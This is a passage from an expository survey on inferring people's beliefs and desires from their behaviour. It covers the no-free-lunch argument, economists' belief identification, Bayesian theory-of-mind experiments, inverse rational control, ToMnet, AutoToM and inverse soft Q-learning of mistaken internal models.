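- She wants nothing, and her planner is a fixed list of what she does in each situation.
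- She gains a point whenever she does what she in fact does, and her planner picks the action that earns the most points immediately.
- She loses a point whenever she does what she in fact does, and her planner picks the action that earns the fewest points immediately.

A program for any complete explanation of her behaviour, including the true one, must contain enough information to generate her policy. A few more lines of code would turn that policy into any of these three explanations, so the true explanation can't be much simpler than they are.

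Reversing both the goal and the planning in the true explanation gives another rival. Suppose the investor wants to keep her savings and plans competently from a gloomy forecast. An observer could say instead that she wants to lose her savings and consistently chooses whatever serves her aims worst. The two reversals cancel, so her behaviour is the same, and they make the program only slightly longer. A robot that accepted this explanation would try to help her lose money. If it accepted the first explanation on the list, it would see nothing to help with, and if it accepted the second, it would conclude that she already acts perfectly.

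These results depend on the programming language, because a designer could invent one in which the true explanation has a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of a reward function, have short programs. They also conjecture that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, partly because a full account of someone's biases needs many precise numbers, such as how much more an irrelevant figure affects what she will pay for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, we can't identify the true explanation by its simplicity, because its reversal is about equally simple.

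Besides favouring simple explanations, an observer can assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This would let him dismiss the investor who tries to lose money, but not tell the pessimist from the investor who needs cash. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that the observer needs some assumption of this kind, which they call a normative assumption. They argue that people must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about who has made a mistake. Davidson's principle of charity is one example.

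Another reply is that the observer might learn which planners are likely from research on resource rationality, which explains many apparent biases as good uses of limited thinking time. The observer would then need no judgement about what people ought to want. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this seems extremely hard in practice, and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

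Asking the investor what she wants doesn't solve the problem, because what she says is part of her behaviour. If her policy includes telling people that she wants to keep her savings, the reversed explanation covers this too. The theorem takes only a policy as data, so it doesn't cover evidence from inside her brain, but an observer with that evidence would still have to decide which brain states count as wants. The theorem leaves open whether machines can learn what people want, but it shows that they would need some assumption about people that they can't get from behaviour.

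### What economists assume in order to recover beliefs

Economists who want to recover beliefs look for settings where they can defend such an assumption. The simplest case is when everyone knows what the person wants. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis servers by Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong, which assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The value of a serve is then the server's own estimate of the chance of winning after it, so the choice of where to serve reveals something about that estimate. The researchers also had to restrict the form these beliefs could take, because there were still more unknowns than observations. They concluded that servers played suboptimally because their beliefs were distorted. In this model, a server who was also saving energy for the next set or protecting a sore shoulder would appear to have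 a strange belief.

Even when researchers know the reward, a poor choice need not come from a mistaken belief. *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition* (Aguirregabiria, 2019) describes a study by Hortaçsu and Puller of firms selling electricity in Texas. Hortaçsu and Puller had data on the firms' costs, so they could calculate what each firm should have bid. Large firms responded well to their rivals, but small firms' bids sold little power even when selling more would have been profitable. After interviewing traders, the researchers attributed this to the limited strategic ability of the small firms' bidding departments. If they had assumed that every firm chose well given its beliefs, they would have had to attribute odd beliefs to the small firms.

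Laboratory experiments give researchers more control over rewards. Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether, for example, showed people balls drawn from one of two hidden cages and asked which cage they came from. Suppose the first cage holds four red balls and two white ones, the second holds three of each, and a participant sees six draws, with each ball put back before the next. She wins the same prize for naming either cage correctly, so she should name the one she thinks more likely. If both cages were equally likely to be used, she should name the first after four or more red draws. If the first cage had a one-in-three chance of being used, she should require at least five, and if it had a two-in-three chance, at least three. Someone who always requires four is ignoring these starting odds, and a liking for one of the cages would not explain this pattern well. Rawat and Rust report that Mu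 and colleagues, who reanalysed such data in 2025, traced suboptimal choices to beliefs that departed from Bayes' rule. This result may not apply to how people judge the state of a falling market.

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know the rewards, so they look for something that changes a person's beliefs without changing her wants. In *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020) developed this approach for competing firms and applied it to McDonald's and Burger King in the early years of fast food in the United Kingdom. Burger King was much less likely to open a store where it already had several, but the number of McDonald's stores made almost no difference. McDonald's did respond to Burger King's stores. According to Aguirregabiria, standard models in which competing firms predict each other correctly can't explain this. Burger King may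 have lost little business to McDonald's, or it may have misjudged what McDonald's would do. Researchers can't tell which from Burger King's openings alone, because its decisions depended on how much a rival store would cost it multiplied by how likely it thought a rival store was.

The solution is to find a variable that, in Aguirregabiria's description, affects one firm's costs or revenue without directly affecting its rivals' profits. Suppose this variable is the distance from a town to the nearest McDonald's depot. That distance matters to Burger King only as a clue to where McDonald's will open. The following figures are invented.

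| Distance to McDonald's depot | Actual chance that McDonald's opens | Burger King's log-odds of opening |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Medium | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Near | 0.8 | −0.7 |

Let B be the probability that Burger King assigns to McDonald's opening. Burger King's log-odds of opening are a + bB, where a and b depend on its profits but not on the distance. McDonald's actual chance of opening rises by 0.2 from the first row to the second, and by 0.4 from the second to the third. If Burger King's beliefs were correct, its log-odds would therefore fall twice as much in the second step as in the first, whatever a and b were. They fall by 0.5 and then by only 0.2, so Burger King must be wrong about McDonald's at one or more of these distances.

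To find out where the mistake lies, the observer must already know some of the company's beliefs. Suppose he is confident that Burger King is right about towns at far and medium distances. Then b is −0.5 / 0.2 = −2.5, and the further drop of 0.2 means B rises by only 0.08, to 0.48. Burger King thinks McDonald's has about an even chance of opening near its depot, when the real chance is 0.8. The discussion-paper version of *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* shows more generally that, with such a variable and good estimates of beliefs at several of its values, researchers can recover both payoffs and the remaining beliefs.

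For the investor, the figures on past recoveries serve the same purpose as the depot, because they might change her forecast but not her need for cash. A television report about failing banks would be less useful, since it might also frighten her into wanting more cash. *Inference in Games Without Nash Equilibrium* (2018), a study of the opening hours of McDonald's and KFC in China, instead uses differences between markets in the number of options open to each firm. With this variation, researchers can recover payoffs and beliefs up to a choice of scale. The study rejects the hypothesis that KFC's beliefs were unbiased.

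A compromise is to assume that people are right about part of their situation and infer their other beliefs from what they do. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) discusses an approach of this kind by An, Hu and Xiao. In the stock example from the previous section, suppose the investor also owns a savings bond that pays a fixed 1 per cent, and the observer assumes that she understands the bond correctly. A pessimist with no need for cash would have a 0.269 chance of cashing it in, and an investor who needed cash would have a 0.993 chance. The observer can use this difference to learn how much she values cash, and then work out her forecast from her sales of shares. This works only if she values cash equally in both decisions, which she might not do if she thinks of the bond as her pension.

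Records of outcomes can also help, because an observer can use them to work out what an accurate belief would have been. Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, considers an employer who hires fewer people from one group than from another, although both groups do equally well in the job. The employer may underestimate the first group or simply prefer the second, and either would produce the same hiring gap. Duraj shows that an analyst can tell these explanations apart with data on both choices and outcomes, if the choices come from a wide enough range of options. His proof assumes that the value of a prize does not depend on how events turn out, which is the assumption Tsakas wanted to avoid.

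The observer can also ask people what they expect. The economist Charles Manski has long argued that surveys should collect expectations as numerical probabilities, which researchers can then combine with data on choices. An investor who gives a further fall an 80 per cent chance tells the observer much that he could not learn from her sales. He must still assume that she understands the question, answers honestly and acts on the belief she reports. Paying her for accuracy might encourage care, but if money is worth more to her in a crash, the payment could distort her answer just as a bet could.

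### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied an easier case, in which observers know an AI system's goal and the system always picks the action it expects to serve that goal best. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where observers have watched it. Observers still don't know the rest of its internal model, which determines what it will do in a new environment.

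One example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. In the original environment, 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. All of these patients do well on the second treatment, but only half do well on the first. A hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take another drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure were good. Based on the data, the success rate among the new patients could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1 for the second treatment and from 0.2 to 0.8 for the first. These ranges overlap, so an observer can't rule out either choice.

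Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that match the original data exactly. In one (model A), the first treatment would work for 20 per cent of the new patients and the second for 80 per cent. In the other (model B), the first would work for 80 per cent and the second for 40 per cent. A system with model A would choose the second treatment and a system with model B would choose the first, although nobody could have told the two systems apart beforehand.

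Under their main theorem, an observer can be sure that a competent system will not choose an action if the best result the data allow for it is worse than the worst result they allow for another action. This is more likely when the new conditions were already common in the original environment. Suppose 90 per cent of patients had good blood pressure in the original environment. Of all patients on the second treatment, 80 per cent both had good blood pressure and did well, compared with only 10 per cent on the first. The possible success rates under the new conditions would then be 0.8 to 0.9 for the second treatment and 0.1 to 0.2 for the first, so the observer could rule out the first.

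Bellot and colleagues also show that observers can't infer from behaviour alone whether an AI system expects its own decisions to be fair or harmful. They take this as a reason to study the internal models of AI systems directly, or to design systems whose models people can inspect.

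## Inferring what a person has not seen or wrongly takes to be true

An observer can't separate a person's beliefs from her wants using her choices alone, but he often knows what she could have seen, which is also evidence of what she believes. For example, if he knows that the investor on the night shift missed the news of the bank rescue, he can estimate her forecast before she makes any trade.

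Evidence about what a person has seen is most useful for inferring false beliefs, since these often arise when something changes out of sight. Suppose a woman walks to the fridge for milk that her flatmate finished an hour ago. A household robot that assumes she knows what it knows can't explain the trip, because she would then know the milk is gone. If the robot keeps track of what she has seen, it can infer that she wants milk and thinks there is some left.

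### Acting on a partial view

Computer scientists model the decisions of someone who can't see everything that matters as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step, she observes part of the world and updates her belief, which gives a probability to every state the world might be in. She then picks the action that does best on average across those states, weighted by their probabilities. The action may change both the world and what she can see next, so a sensible person will sometimes go out of her way just to look.

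An observer has to simulate this cycle from her position to explain her behaviour. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues illustrate this in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017) with a hungry student who leaves his office for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to his campus, which has two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats at the Korean one. People who watched an animation of this judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck, although it was not on campus that day.

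Some invented numbers can illustrate how an observer reaches this conclusion. Suppose the student values a Korean lunch at 6, a Lebanese one at 2 and a Mexican one at 10. Walking straight to the Korean truck subtracts 1, which leaves 5. Walking round the building subtracts 3, so he ends up with 7 if he finds the Mexican truck there. If he doesn't, he goes back to the Korean truck, which brings the total subtracted to 5 and leaves him with 1. Let p be the probability he gives to the Mexican truck being in the far spot. Going round is then worth 7p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 6p, which is more than 5 only if p is above two-thirds. If he valued a Mexican lunch at 16, going round would be worth 1 + 12p, and any p above one-third would be enough.

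The detour therefore suggests that he was confident of finding the truck, or that he likes Mexican food very much, or both. Suppose the observer starts with equal probabilities for four combinations of belief and liking, and models him as noisily rational with β = 1.

| Student's belief and liking | Chance of going round | Probability once he has gone round |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (p = 0.9), mild liking (10) | 0.80 | 0.35 |
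| Doubtful (p = 0.3), mild liking (10) | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Confident (p = 0.9), strong liking (16) | 0.999 | 0.43 |
| Doubtful (p = 0.3), strong liking (16) | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The probability that the student was confident has risen from 0.5 to 0.78. If a friend tells the observer that the student likes Mexican food only mildly, it rises to 0.89, because a student with a mild liking would be unlikely to make the detour unless he was confident. If the friend instead says that the student loves it, the probability falls to 0.71. The observer has to infer belief and desire together, because estimating belief first and desire afterwards would miss this connection.

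Once the student sees the Lebanese truck, he knows that the Mexican truck isn't there. Returning to the Korean truck is worth 6 − 2 = 4 to him, compared with 2 for eating where he is. His return shows that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese by enough to make the walk back worthwhile.

For a single action, the general calculation is

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation).

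The last factor is the observer's prior. P(percept | situation) describes what the student can see from where he stands, P(new belief | percept, old belief) describes what he concludes from it, and P(action | new belief, desires) describes how he acts on that conclusion. Because the situation is also one of the unknowns, an observer who couldn't see behind the building could use the same formula to learn about the trucks. If the student goes behind the building and doesn't come back, there is probably a truck there that he likes better than the Korean one.

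Each factor contains an assumption about people. In the model used by Baker and colleagues, the student notices everything in his line of sight and updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule. But real people can look at a van without noticing what it sells. *Frugal inference for control* adds that working out what an observation implies takes time, computation, memory and energy, so a sensible person may not always do it. An observer who ignores this will credit people with knowledge they could have acquired but didn't.

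### How well the model matched people's judgements

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues showed animations like the one above to 17 people at MIT and analysed the answers of 16, because one had misunderstood the instructions. The participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed about the far parking spot before setting out. The 73 scenarios varied the trucks present, the shape of the building, the starting point and the path.

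The researchers compared the full model with three simpler ones. TrueBelief assumes that the student knows where every truck is, as most inverse reinforcement learning would. NoCost gives him beliefs but doesn't penalize walking. A detour is then weak evidence of how confident he is, since even a slim chance of finding a better truck would justify one. MotionHeuristic has no mental states and converts movements towards or away from each truck directly into ratings, using ten numbers fitted to the participants' answers.

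In a second experiment, the participants had to work out facts that only the agent could see. Baker and colleagues recruited 200 people online and analysed 176, because a server error lost the rest of the data. Three food carts (Afghani, Burmese and Colombian) stood in the north, west and east of a building, but the participants couldn't see which was where. They knew that the agent preferred Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed.

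In one scenario he looks at the north cart, walks to the west one, then returns north to eat. An observer can work out all three carts' positions from this path. He leaves the north cart at first, so it is not an open Afghani cart, but he is willing to eat there in the end. If the west cart were Colombian, he would go on to look for Afghani food in the east. So the west cart must be Afghani and closed, the north cart Burmese, and the east cart Colombian. The participants overwhelmingly gave this answer, and so did the full model.

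The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with the participants' average ratings on scenarios not used to fit the model. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

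TrueBelief can't represent a mistaken belief, so it was bound to fail at inferring beliefs. Its lower score on desires matters more to anyone designing a robot. A model that leaves out false beliefs can only attribute a person's walk towards an absent truck to some liking for the trucks that are present, so it gets the person's desires wrong as well.

The results for beliefs are less clear-cut. MotionHeuristic predicted belief ratings about as well as the full model, although its predictions fell mostly into two clusters and missed the finer differences. The case against it is that it predicted desires poorly and that the researchers had to refit it for the second experiment, with 48 numbers instead of ten.

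The 0.91 correlation for desires is also less impressive than it looks, because the scenarios fell into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" and "checks the far spot and comes back", and desire ratings hardly varied within a type. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no relation to people's ratings of desire, but they were still related to ratings of belief, with a partial correlation of 0.28. The model therefore captured some of the effect of small changes in layout on what people thought the student believed.

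All these scores measure agreement with human judges. The student was a triangle on a screen, so there was no real belief to compare with the ratings. The display in the first experiment also marked the area the agent could see at every step, which a robot would have to work out for itself. Baker and colleagues suggest that people probably do plan efficiently when they walk towards food, so observers who assume efficiency will often be right there. They warn that observers may also assume it in settings where people plan badly. A robot that copied human judges would then make the same mistakes.

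### A detour with rival explanations

An observer may also have to decide whether a false belief or weakness of will explains an action. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models both. Its agents choose noisily and may have false beliefs. They may also discount later rewards hyperbolically, which means a reward loses value steeply over a short delay and more gently after that. Such a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, so she can make a plan and then abandon it when a temptation is near.

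In one example, Beth is looking for somewhere to eat in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. The shortest way to the café passes a donut shop. Beth takes a longer way, past the noodle shop, and eats at the café. The noodle shop is closed, and the observer doesn't know whether Beth knew this.

She may have wanted noodles, walked to the shop thinking it was open, found it closed and settled for the café. Or she may have wanted the café all along and avoided the shorter route because she knew she would give in to the donuts. She may also have strayed from the best route by mistake. All three explanations fit the same path, but they imply different things about what she would like for lunch tomorrow.

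The software computes how probable Beth's path is for each combination of her belief about the noodle shop, how much she values each restaurant, her discounting and her rationality coefficient. If she was sure that the noodle shop was open, the path is probable only if she likes noodles a lot. If she thought it was closed, the path does not depend on how much she likes noodles, so the observer cannot learn her liking for them from it. An observer who wrongly assumed that she knew everything would miss good evidence that she wanted noodles.

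The temptation explanation requires Beth's preferences to fall within a narrower range. She must like the café more than donuts, or she would have gone to the donut shop, but not so much more that she would trust herself to walk past the donuts, or she would have taken the short route. The observer has to average over all the values she might put on the café, including the many that make this path unlikely. If only one value in ten made the path likely, the temptation explanation would get about a tenth of the support it would get if every value did.

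Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain Beth's path in their own words, and another 31 to explain Alice's. Alice set off towards the café and ended up in the donut shop beside it, although another branch of the donut shop was nearer to where she started. Some people thought she had given in to temptation. Others suggested that she didn't know the nearer branch was open, or that she preferred the further one. For both paths, false beliefs and preferences scored higher than temptation as explanations, and the model gave the same result.

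This ranking depended on what people knew about the agent. In another experiment, Evans and colleagues told 120 participants that the agent had accurate knowledge of the restaurants and showed them that she had gone to the café on two earlier trips. Explanations involving temptation then scored highest. So the experiments show that people explain actions by false beliefs when the agent might well be ignorant, which is what Grandy's principle of humanity would recommend. They don't show that false beliefs are generally a better explanation than weak will.

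A third experiment tested whether people would infer a preference that went against most of the agent's choices. Fifty participants watched an agent choose donuts twice and the café once, by the long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the participants agreed, with a margin of error of seven points. That is too close to an even split to show that people will infer a preference against the majority of choices, but it suggests that they don't simply count choices.

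### Recovering a forager's beliefs from moment to moment

Beth's mistake about the noodle shop lasts until she reaches it, but in many tasks beliefs shift continually. Neuroscientists want to know what an animal believes at each moment so that they can look for that belief in its brain activity. Inverse rational control is a method for inferring these beliefs. It assumes that the animal acts sensibly given its own understanding of the task, which may be wrong, and uses maximum likelihood, searching for the beliefs and wants that make the recorded behaviour most probable.

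In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) tried this kind of inference on a simulated animal with two feeding boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random, and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint about whether any is there. The animal can walk between the boxes, rest in the middle or press a button to open a box. Walking and pressing both reduce the animal's reward, so pressing is worthwhile only when food is likely enough.

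After opening a box, the animal knows that the box is now empty. Its belief that food is there then grows with time, at a speed that depends on how fast it thinks food comes and goes. The simulated animal thought that food appeared in the first box with a probability of 0.2 at each step and disappeared with a probability of 0.1, when the real figures were 0.15 and 0.05. If we ignore the coloured light, its belief three steps after emptying the box would be 0.44, and an animal with the right figures would believe 0.37. (How people come to hold wrong rules like these, and how a robot can estimate them, is the subject of the next section.)

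The researchers see the colours and the actions but not the belief. Their algorithm starts with a guess about the animal's assumptions and costs, and uses that guess to estimate the belief at every time step. It then adjusts the guess to make the actions more probable given those beliefs, and repeats the process until the fit stops improving. After 5,000 time steps of behaviour, the estimated beliefs correlated strongly with the simulated animal's actual beliefs, and the estimated assumptions and costs were close to the true ones.

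The algorithm's remaining errors followed a pattern of overestimating both how plentiful the animal thought food was and how much it disliked pressing the button. These errors offset each other, because an animal that expects food to return quickly but dislikes pressing the button will wait about as long between presses as one that expects food to return slowly and doesn't mind pressing. Beliefs are hard to separate from wants for this reason, but the error was small here because the researchers had fixed nearly everything else about the task. Wu and colleagues also simulated a second animal from their estimates, and it behaved much like the original. This suggests that the estimates predict behavior well, but it adds little evidence that they are right.

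The method for the feeding boxes becomes too slow when an animal can move anywhere and at any speed. To address this, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, first trained neural networks to act well under a whole range of possible assumptions about the task. They could then search for the assumptions that best fitted an animal's behaviour without solving the planning problem again at every step. They tested the method on simulated agents in a virtual-reality task, where each agent had to steer to the place where a "firefly" had briefly flashed, with only a noisy sense of its own movement. The method recovered the agents' assumptions to within the expected error in almost all cases, and its estimates of their beliefs about the firefly's position closely matched their actual beliefs.

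These results are good, but the test was easy. The researchers had built the simulated animals from the same equations they used to interpret them, so the correct explanation was always among the candidates. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that a good fit to real data wouldn't show that the animal belongs to their class of models. Pitkow has described a harder test, in which he and his colleagues trained an artificial neural network on a version of the foraging task and analysed its behaviour in the same way. They then found the properties of the network's activity that implemented the beliefs they had inferred. Nobody had written those beliefs into the network, so this is better evidence that the method finds something real, though it doesn't show that the method works on animals or people.

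### Learning about false beliefs from examples

In all the methods so far, researchers specify in advance what an agent can see, how it updates its beliefs and how it plans. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) asked whether a neural network could learn these things from agents' behaviour. (Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to others "theory of mind".) One part of their system, ToMnet, summarised an agent's behaviour in past episodes, another summarised its behaviour so far in the current episode, and a third used both summaries to predict what the agent would do next.

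The researchers tested ToMnet with a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists have used with children since the 1980s. In the original, Sally puts a toy in one place and leaves, someone moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look. In the version for ToMnet, a simulated agent in a maze sees the blue object it prefers but has to visit another square before coming back for it. While the agent is there, the objects may swap places, and the agent can see only two squares in each direction. If the agent sees the swap, it becomes much less likely to turn back towards the blue object's old position. If the swap happens out of view, the agent heads back as before.

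ToMnet's input included the whole maze, so it had to predict how agents would act on a belief that this input contradicted. It predicted the right pattern for agents it had not been trained on, even when its training had contained no swaps. But it didn't learn a sharp limit to the agents' sight, and predicted that swaps too far away for them to see would still affect them somewhat. A designer who wrote the limit into a model by hand would have avoided this error, but would have had to know the limit beforehand. When the researchers mixed agents with different fields of view, ToMnet used each agent's past behaviour to infer roughly how far that agent could see.

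Rabinowitz and colleagues then trained ToMnet to state the agents' beliefs as well as predict their actions. This required agents that reported where they thought each object was, and the reports served as the correct answers during training. The researchers doubted that this would work outside a simulation, since nobody has such a record of other people's beliefs, and no system could predict someone's beliefs about every aspect of the world. Another weakness is that the reports could in principle differ from whatever was guiding the agents, because they were a separate output of the agents' memory and played no part in choosing actions.

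### Language models that propose and score beliefs

Language models can help overcome the lack of training data, because they have already learned from a great deal of text about what people see, think and do. A researcher can describe a situation to a language model and ask what the person in it believes, or use the model within inverse planning, as Zhang and colleagues did with AutoToM.

In one test story, a florist named Kavya sees a batch of fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then sneaks in and nibbles the petals, and Kavya starts to arrange a bouquet with the roses. AutoToM has to infer whether she believes they are fresh. First, a language model (GPT-4o in these tests) extracts the facts and actions from the story in order. It then writes a few candidate values for each hidden variable, such as "Kavya saw the damage" and "Kavya did not see the damage", and AutoToM discards those that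 seem very unlikely. Next, the language model estimates the separate probabilities that inverse planning requires, such as how likely Kavya would be to think the roses are fresh if she hadn't seen the damage. AutoToM combines these using Bayes' rule.

If the answer is still uncertain, AutoToM can add variables and go back to an earlier moment in the story. In Kavya's case, its first model included only the state of the roses, what she observed and what she believed, and it assigned only a moderate probability to her thinking the roses were fresh. Her actions are useful evidence because a florist who knew that the petals were damaged would be unlikely to put the roses in an anniversary bouquet.

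Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM in early 2025 on five sets of questions about mental states. It answered 81 per cent correctly overall, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-4o on its own and 66 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Pro. When they gave it a hand-written list of variables for each set, it scored 83 per cent, only two points more than when it chose the variables itself. Its advantage was greatest on MMToM-QA, which has very long descriptions drawn from video and text, where it scored 76 per cent and GPT-4o scored 44. On BigToM, the set of short everyday stories that includes Kavya's, AutoToM scored 87 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 86.

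The scores suggest that explicit inverse planning helped those language models mainly when there was a lot to keep track of. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the gap may well be a different size now. A version of AutoToM that always considered every moment in the story used more computation and was less accurate, apparently because it took irrelevant events into account.

AutoToM sometimes proposes hypotheses unrelated to the question, especially when a mental variable is vaguely defined. The language model's probability estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar, which is when an observer most needs good estimates. AutoToM also sometimes fails to identify a relevant variable and leaves it out of its model. Each answer requires many calls to the language model, which the more direct approach of *MindZero* is meant to avoid. But because AutoToM works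 in separate steps, a user can inspect them to find out where an answer went wrong.

The test stories also make one part of the task easier than it would be for a robot. In the story about Kavya, the monkey comes in "unbeknownst to her", a phrase that almost reveals the answer. A robot in the flower shop would have to notice the damaged petals itself and keep track of where Kavya was when the monkey came in. If it wrongly concluded that she had been watching, it would infer that she was knowingly selling damaged roses.

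## Inferring a person's mistaken model of how the world responds

A person can see everything that matters and still choose badly because she is wrong about what her actions will do. A driver on an icy road may know where her car is and how fast it is going, and still brake too late because she expects the tyres to grip. To explain her mistake, an observer needs to infer her internal model, the rules by which she thinks the world responds to her actions, rather than keep track of what she has seen.

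Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for inferring a person's mistaken model from her actions. They assume that her actions are close to the best available under her internal model, even if they look poor under the real dynamics. They wanted to help people control machines whose physics is hard to grasp, and they tested the method on the landing game that Dragan described on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

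### Planning with the wrong rules

Software that learns how a machine moves normally needs records of the situation, the action and what happened next. Such records don't show what a person believes, because what happened next followed the real rules. Her expectations affect only which action she chose, so the observer needs equations that connect the two. Reddy and colleagues use these three, written here with M for the internal model:

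π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ M(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

Here s is the current situation, a is an action, and s′ is a situation that might follow. The sum over a′ covers every action she could take. The formula for π(a|s), the probability that she takes action a in situation s, is the noisy-rationality model with β set to 1.

The formula for Q(s, a) is the soft Bellman equation. As before, the value of an action is its immediate reward R plus the discount factor γ times V(s′), the value of the new situation. Both terms are averaged using the probabilities M(s′|s, a) from her internal model. V is a "soft" maximum of the values of her possible actions. If two actions are worth 5 and 0, V is 5.007, and if both are worth 5, V is 5.69. The ordinary Bellman equation would give 5 in both cases.

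Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person's internal model M matches the real dynamics T, and searches for the reward R. Reddy and colleagues instead hold R fixed and search for M. They use tasks whose goal the observer already knows, such as reaching a marked spot, much as the study of tennis servers did. Their algorithm can in principle also work with unknown rewards, but they found that this usually made the correct internal model too difficult to learn.

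### Fitting the internal model to known tasks

In this invented example, a woman drives a remote-controlled cart along a straight track. She chooses setting 1, 2 or 3, and the cart moves once. She thinks the settings move it one, two and three metres. But the cart rolls another metre after the motor stops, so the settings actually move it two, three and four metres. The observer knows where her target is, and she loses 2 points of reward for every metre she misses it by. There are no later moves, so Q is just the reward she expects.

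She chooses setting 3 when the target is three metres away and setting 2 when it is two metres away, and she overshoots both times. The table gives the probability of these choices under four internal models.

| Internal model | Setting 3 for a target at 3 m | Setting 2 for a target at 2 m | Both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cart rolls on (the real dynamics) | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| The cart stops with the motor | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
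| Every setting moves the cart 3 m | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Setting 3 moves it 3 m and the others do nothing | 0.995 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

An observer who had seen only her choice for the three-metre target might wrongly infer that she expects to hit the target whatever she does. Reddy and colleagues warn about this degenerate answer, which can fit any behaviour on a single task. Someone who believed it would have no reason to prefer one setting to another, so it doesn't predict her choice. A worse mistake would be to infer that she thinks only the setting she chose has any effect. That model makes her choice almost certain, so it fits better than the model she really has.

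Seeing her aim for a different target exposes both mistakes. Her goal has changed but her beliefs about the cart have not, so the same internal model must be consistent with both choices. Someone who thought every setting moved the cart three metres would not reliably choose setting 2 for the nearer target. Reddy and colleagues therefore collect behaviour on several tasks and fit one internal model to all of it.

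They also propose an action-intent prior, which assumes that whatever the person expects from an action is something that one of the real actions could produce:

M(s′|s, a) = Σ_b T(s′|s, b) f(b|s, a).

Here b is the action she would have taken if she had understood the real dynamics, and f(b|s, a) is the probability that she had b in mind when she chose a. When she chooses setting 3, she expects the cart to move three metres, which is what setting 2 really does, so b is 2. This prior excludes the model in which two settings do nothing, because no real setting leaves the cart where it is. When a target is several moves away, it also excludes the belief that a single move will reach it. But it also excludes one of her actual beliefs, that setting 1 moves the cart one metre, because no real setting does that.

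Most tasks take many moves, and the observer can't read the values of actions directly off the rewards. Reddy and colleagues' algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, represents the values for each task i with a separate function Qᵢ, while all the tasks share M. It then searches for the Qᵢ and M that minimise

Σᵢ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ −log πᵢ(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σᵢ Σₛ,ₐ δᵢ(s, a)².

The left-hand sum runs over the recorded actions and is large when the estimated values make those actions improbable. In the other sum, δᵢ is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation for task i. It is zero only if someone with internal model M and the known rewards would place those values on her actions. Without this second sum, the algorithm could pick whatever values best fitted the recorded actions, regardless of M. The number ρ sets how heavily these differences count. When there are too many situations to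 check them all, the algorithm checks a random sample.

Economists have arrived at much the same procedure. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 estimator by Luo and Sang that, like inverse soft Q-learning, combines the probability of the observed choices with a penalty for violating the Bellman equation. They also describe an older method, the nested fixed point algorithm, which solves the whole planning problem again for every candidate explanation and so becomes very slow when there are many possible situations.

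### Doing what the person meant

Once a robot has an estimate of someone's internal model, it can use the estimate to correct her commands. Reddy and colleagues call this internal-to-real transfer. The robot works out where the person expects her command to lead, and then executes the action that leads there under the real dynamics. If she gives command h in situation s, it executes the action a that minimises

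D(M(·|s, h) ‖ T(·|s, a)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

When the woman chooses setting 3, the robot infers that she expects a move of three metres and runs the motor at setting 2. When she chooses setting 2, it uses setting 1. It can't fully correct setting 1, because the cart's shortest move is two metres. The robot doesn't need to know where her target is, because her command shows where she wants the cart to go next.

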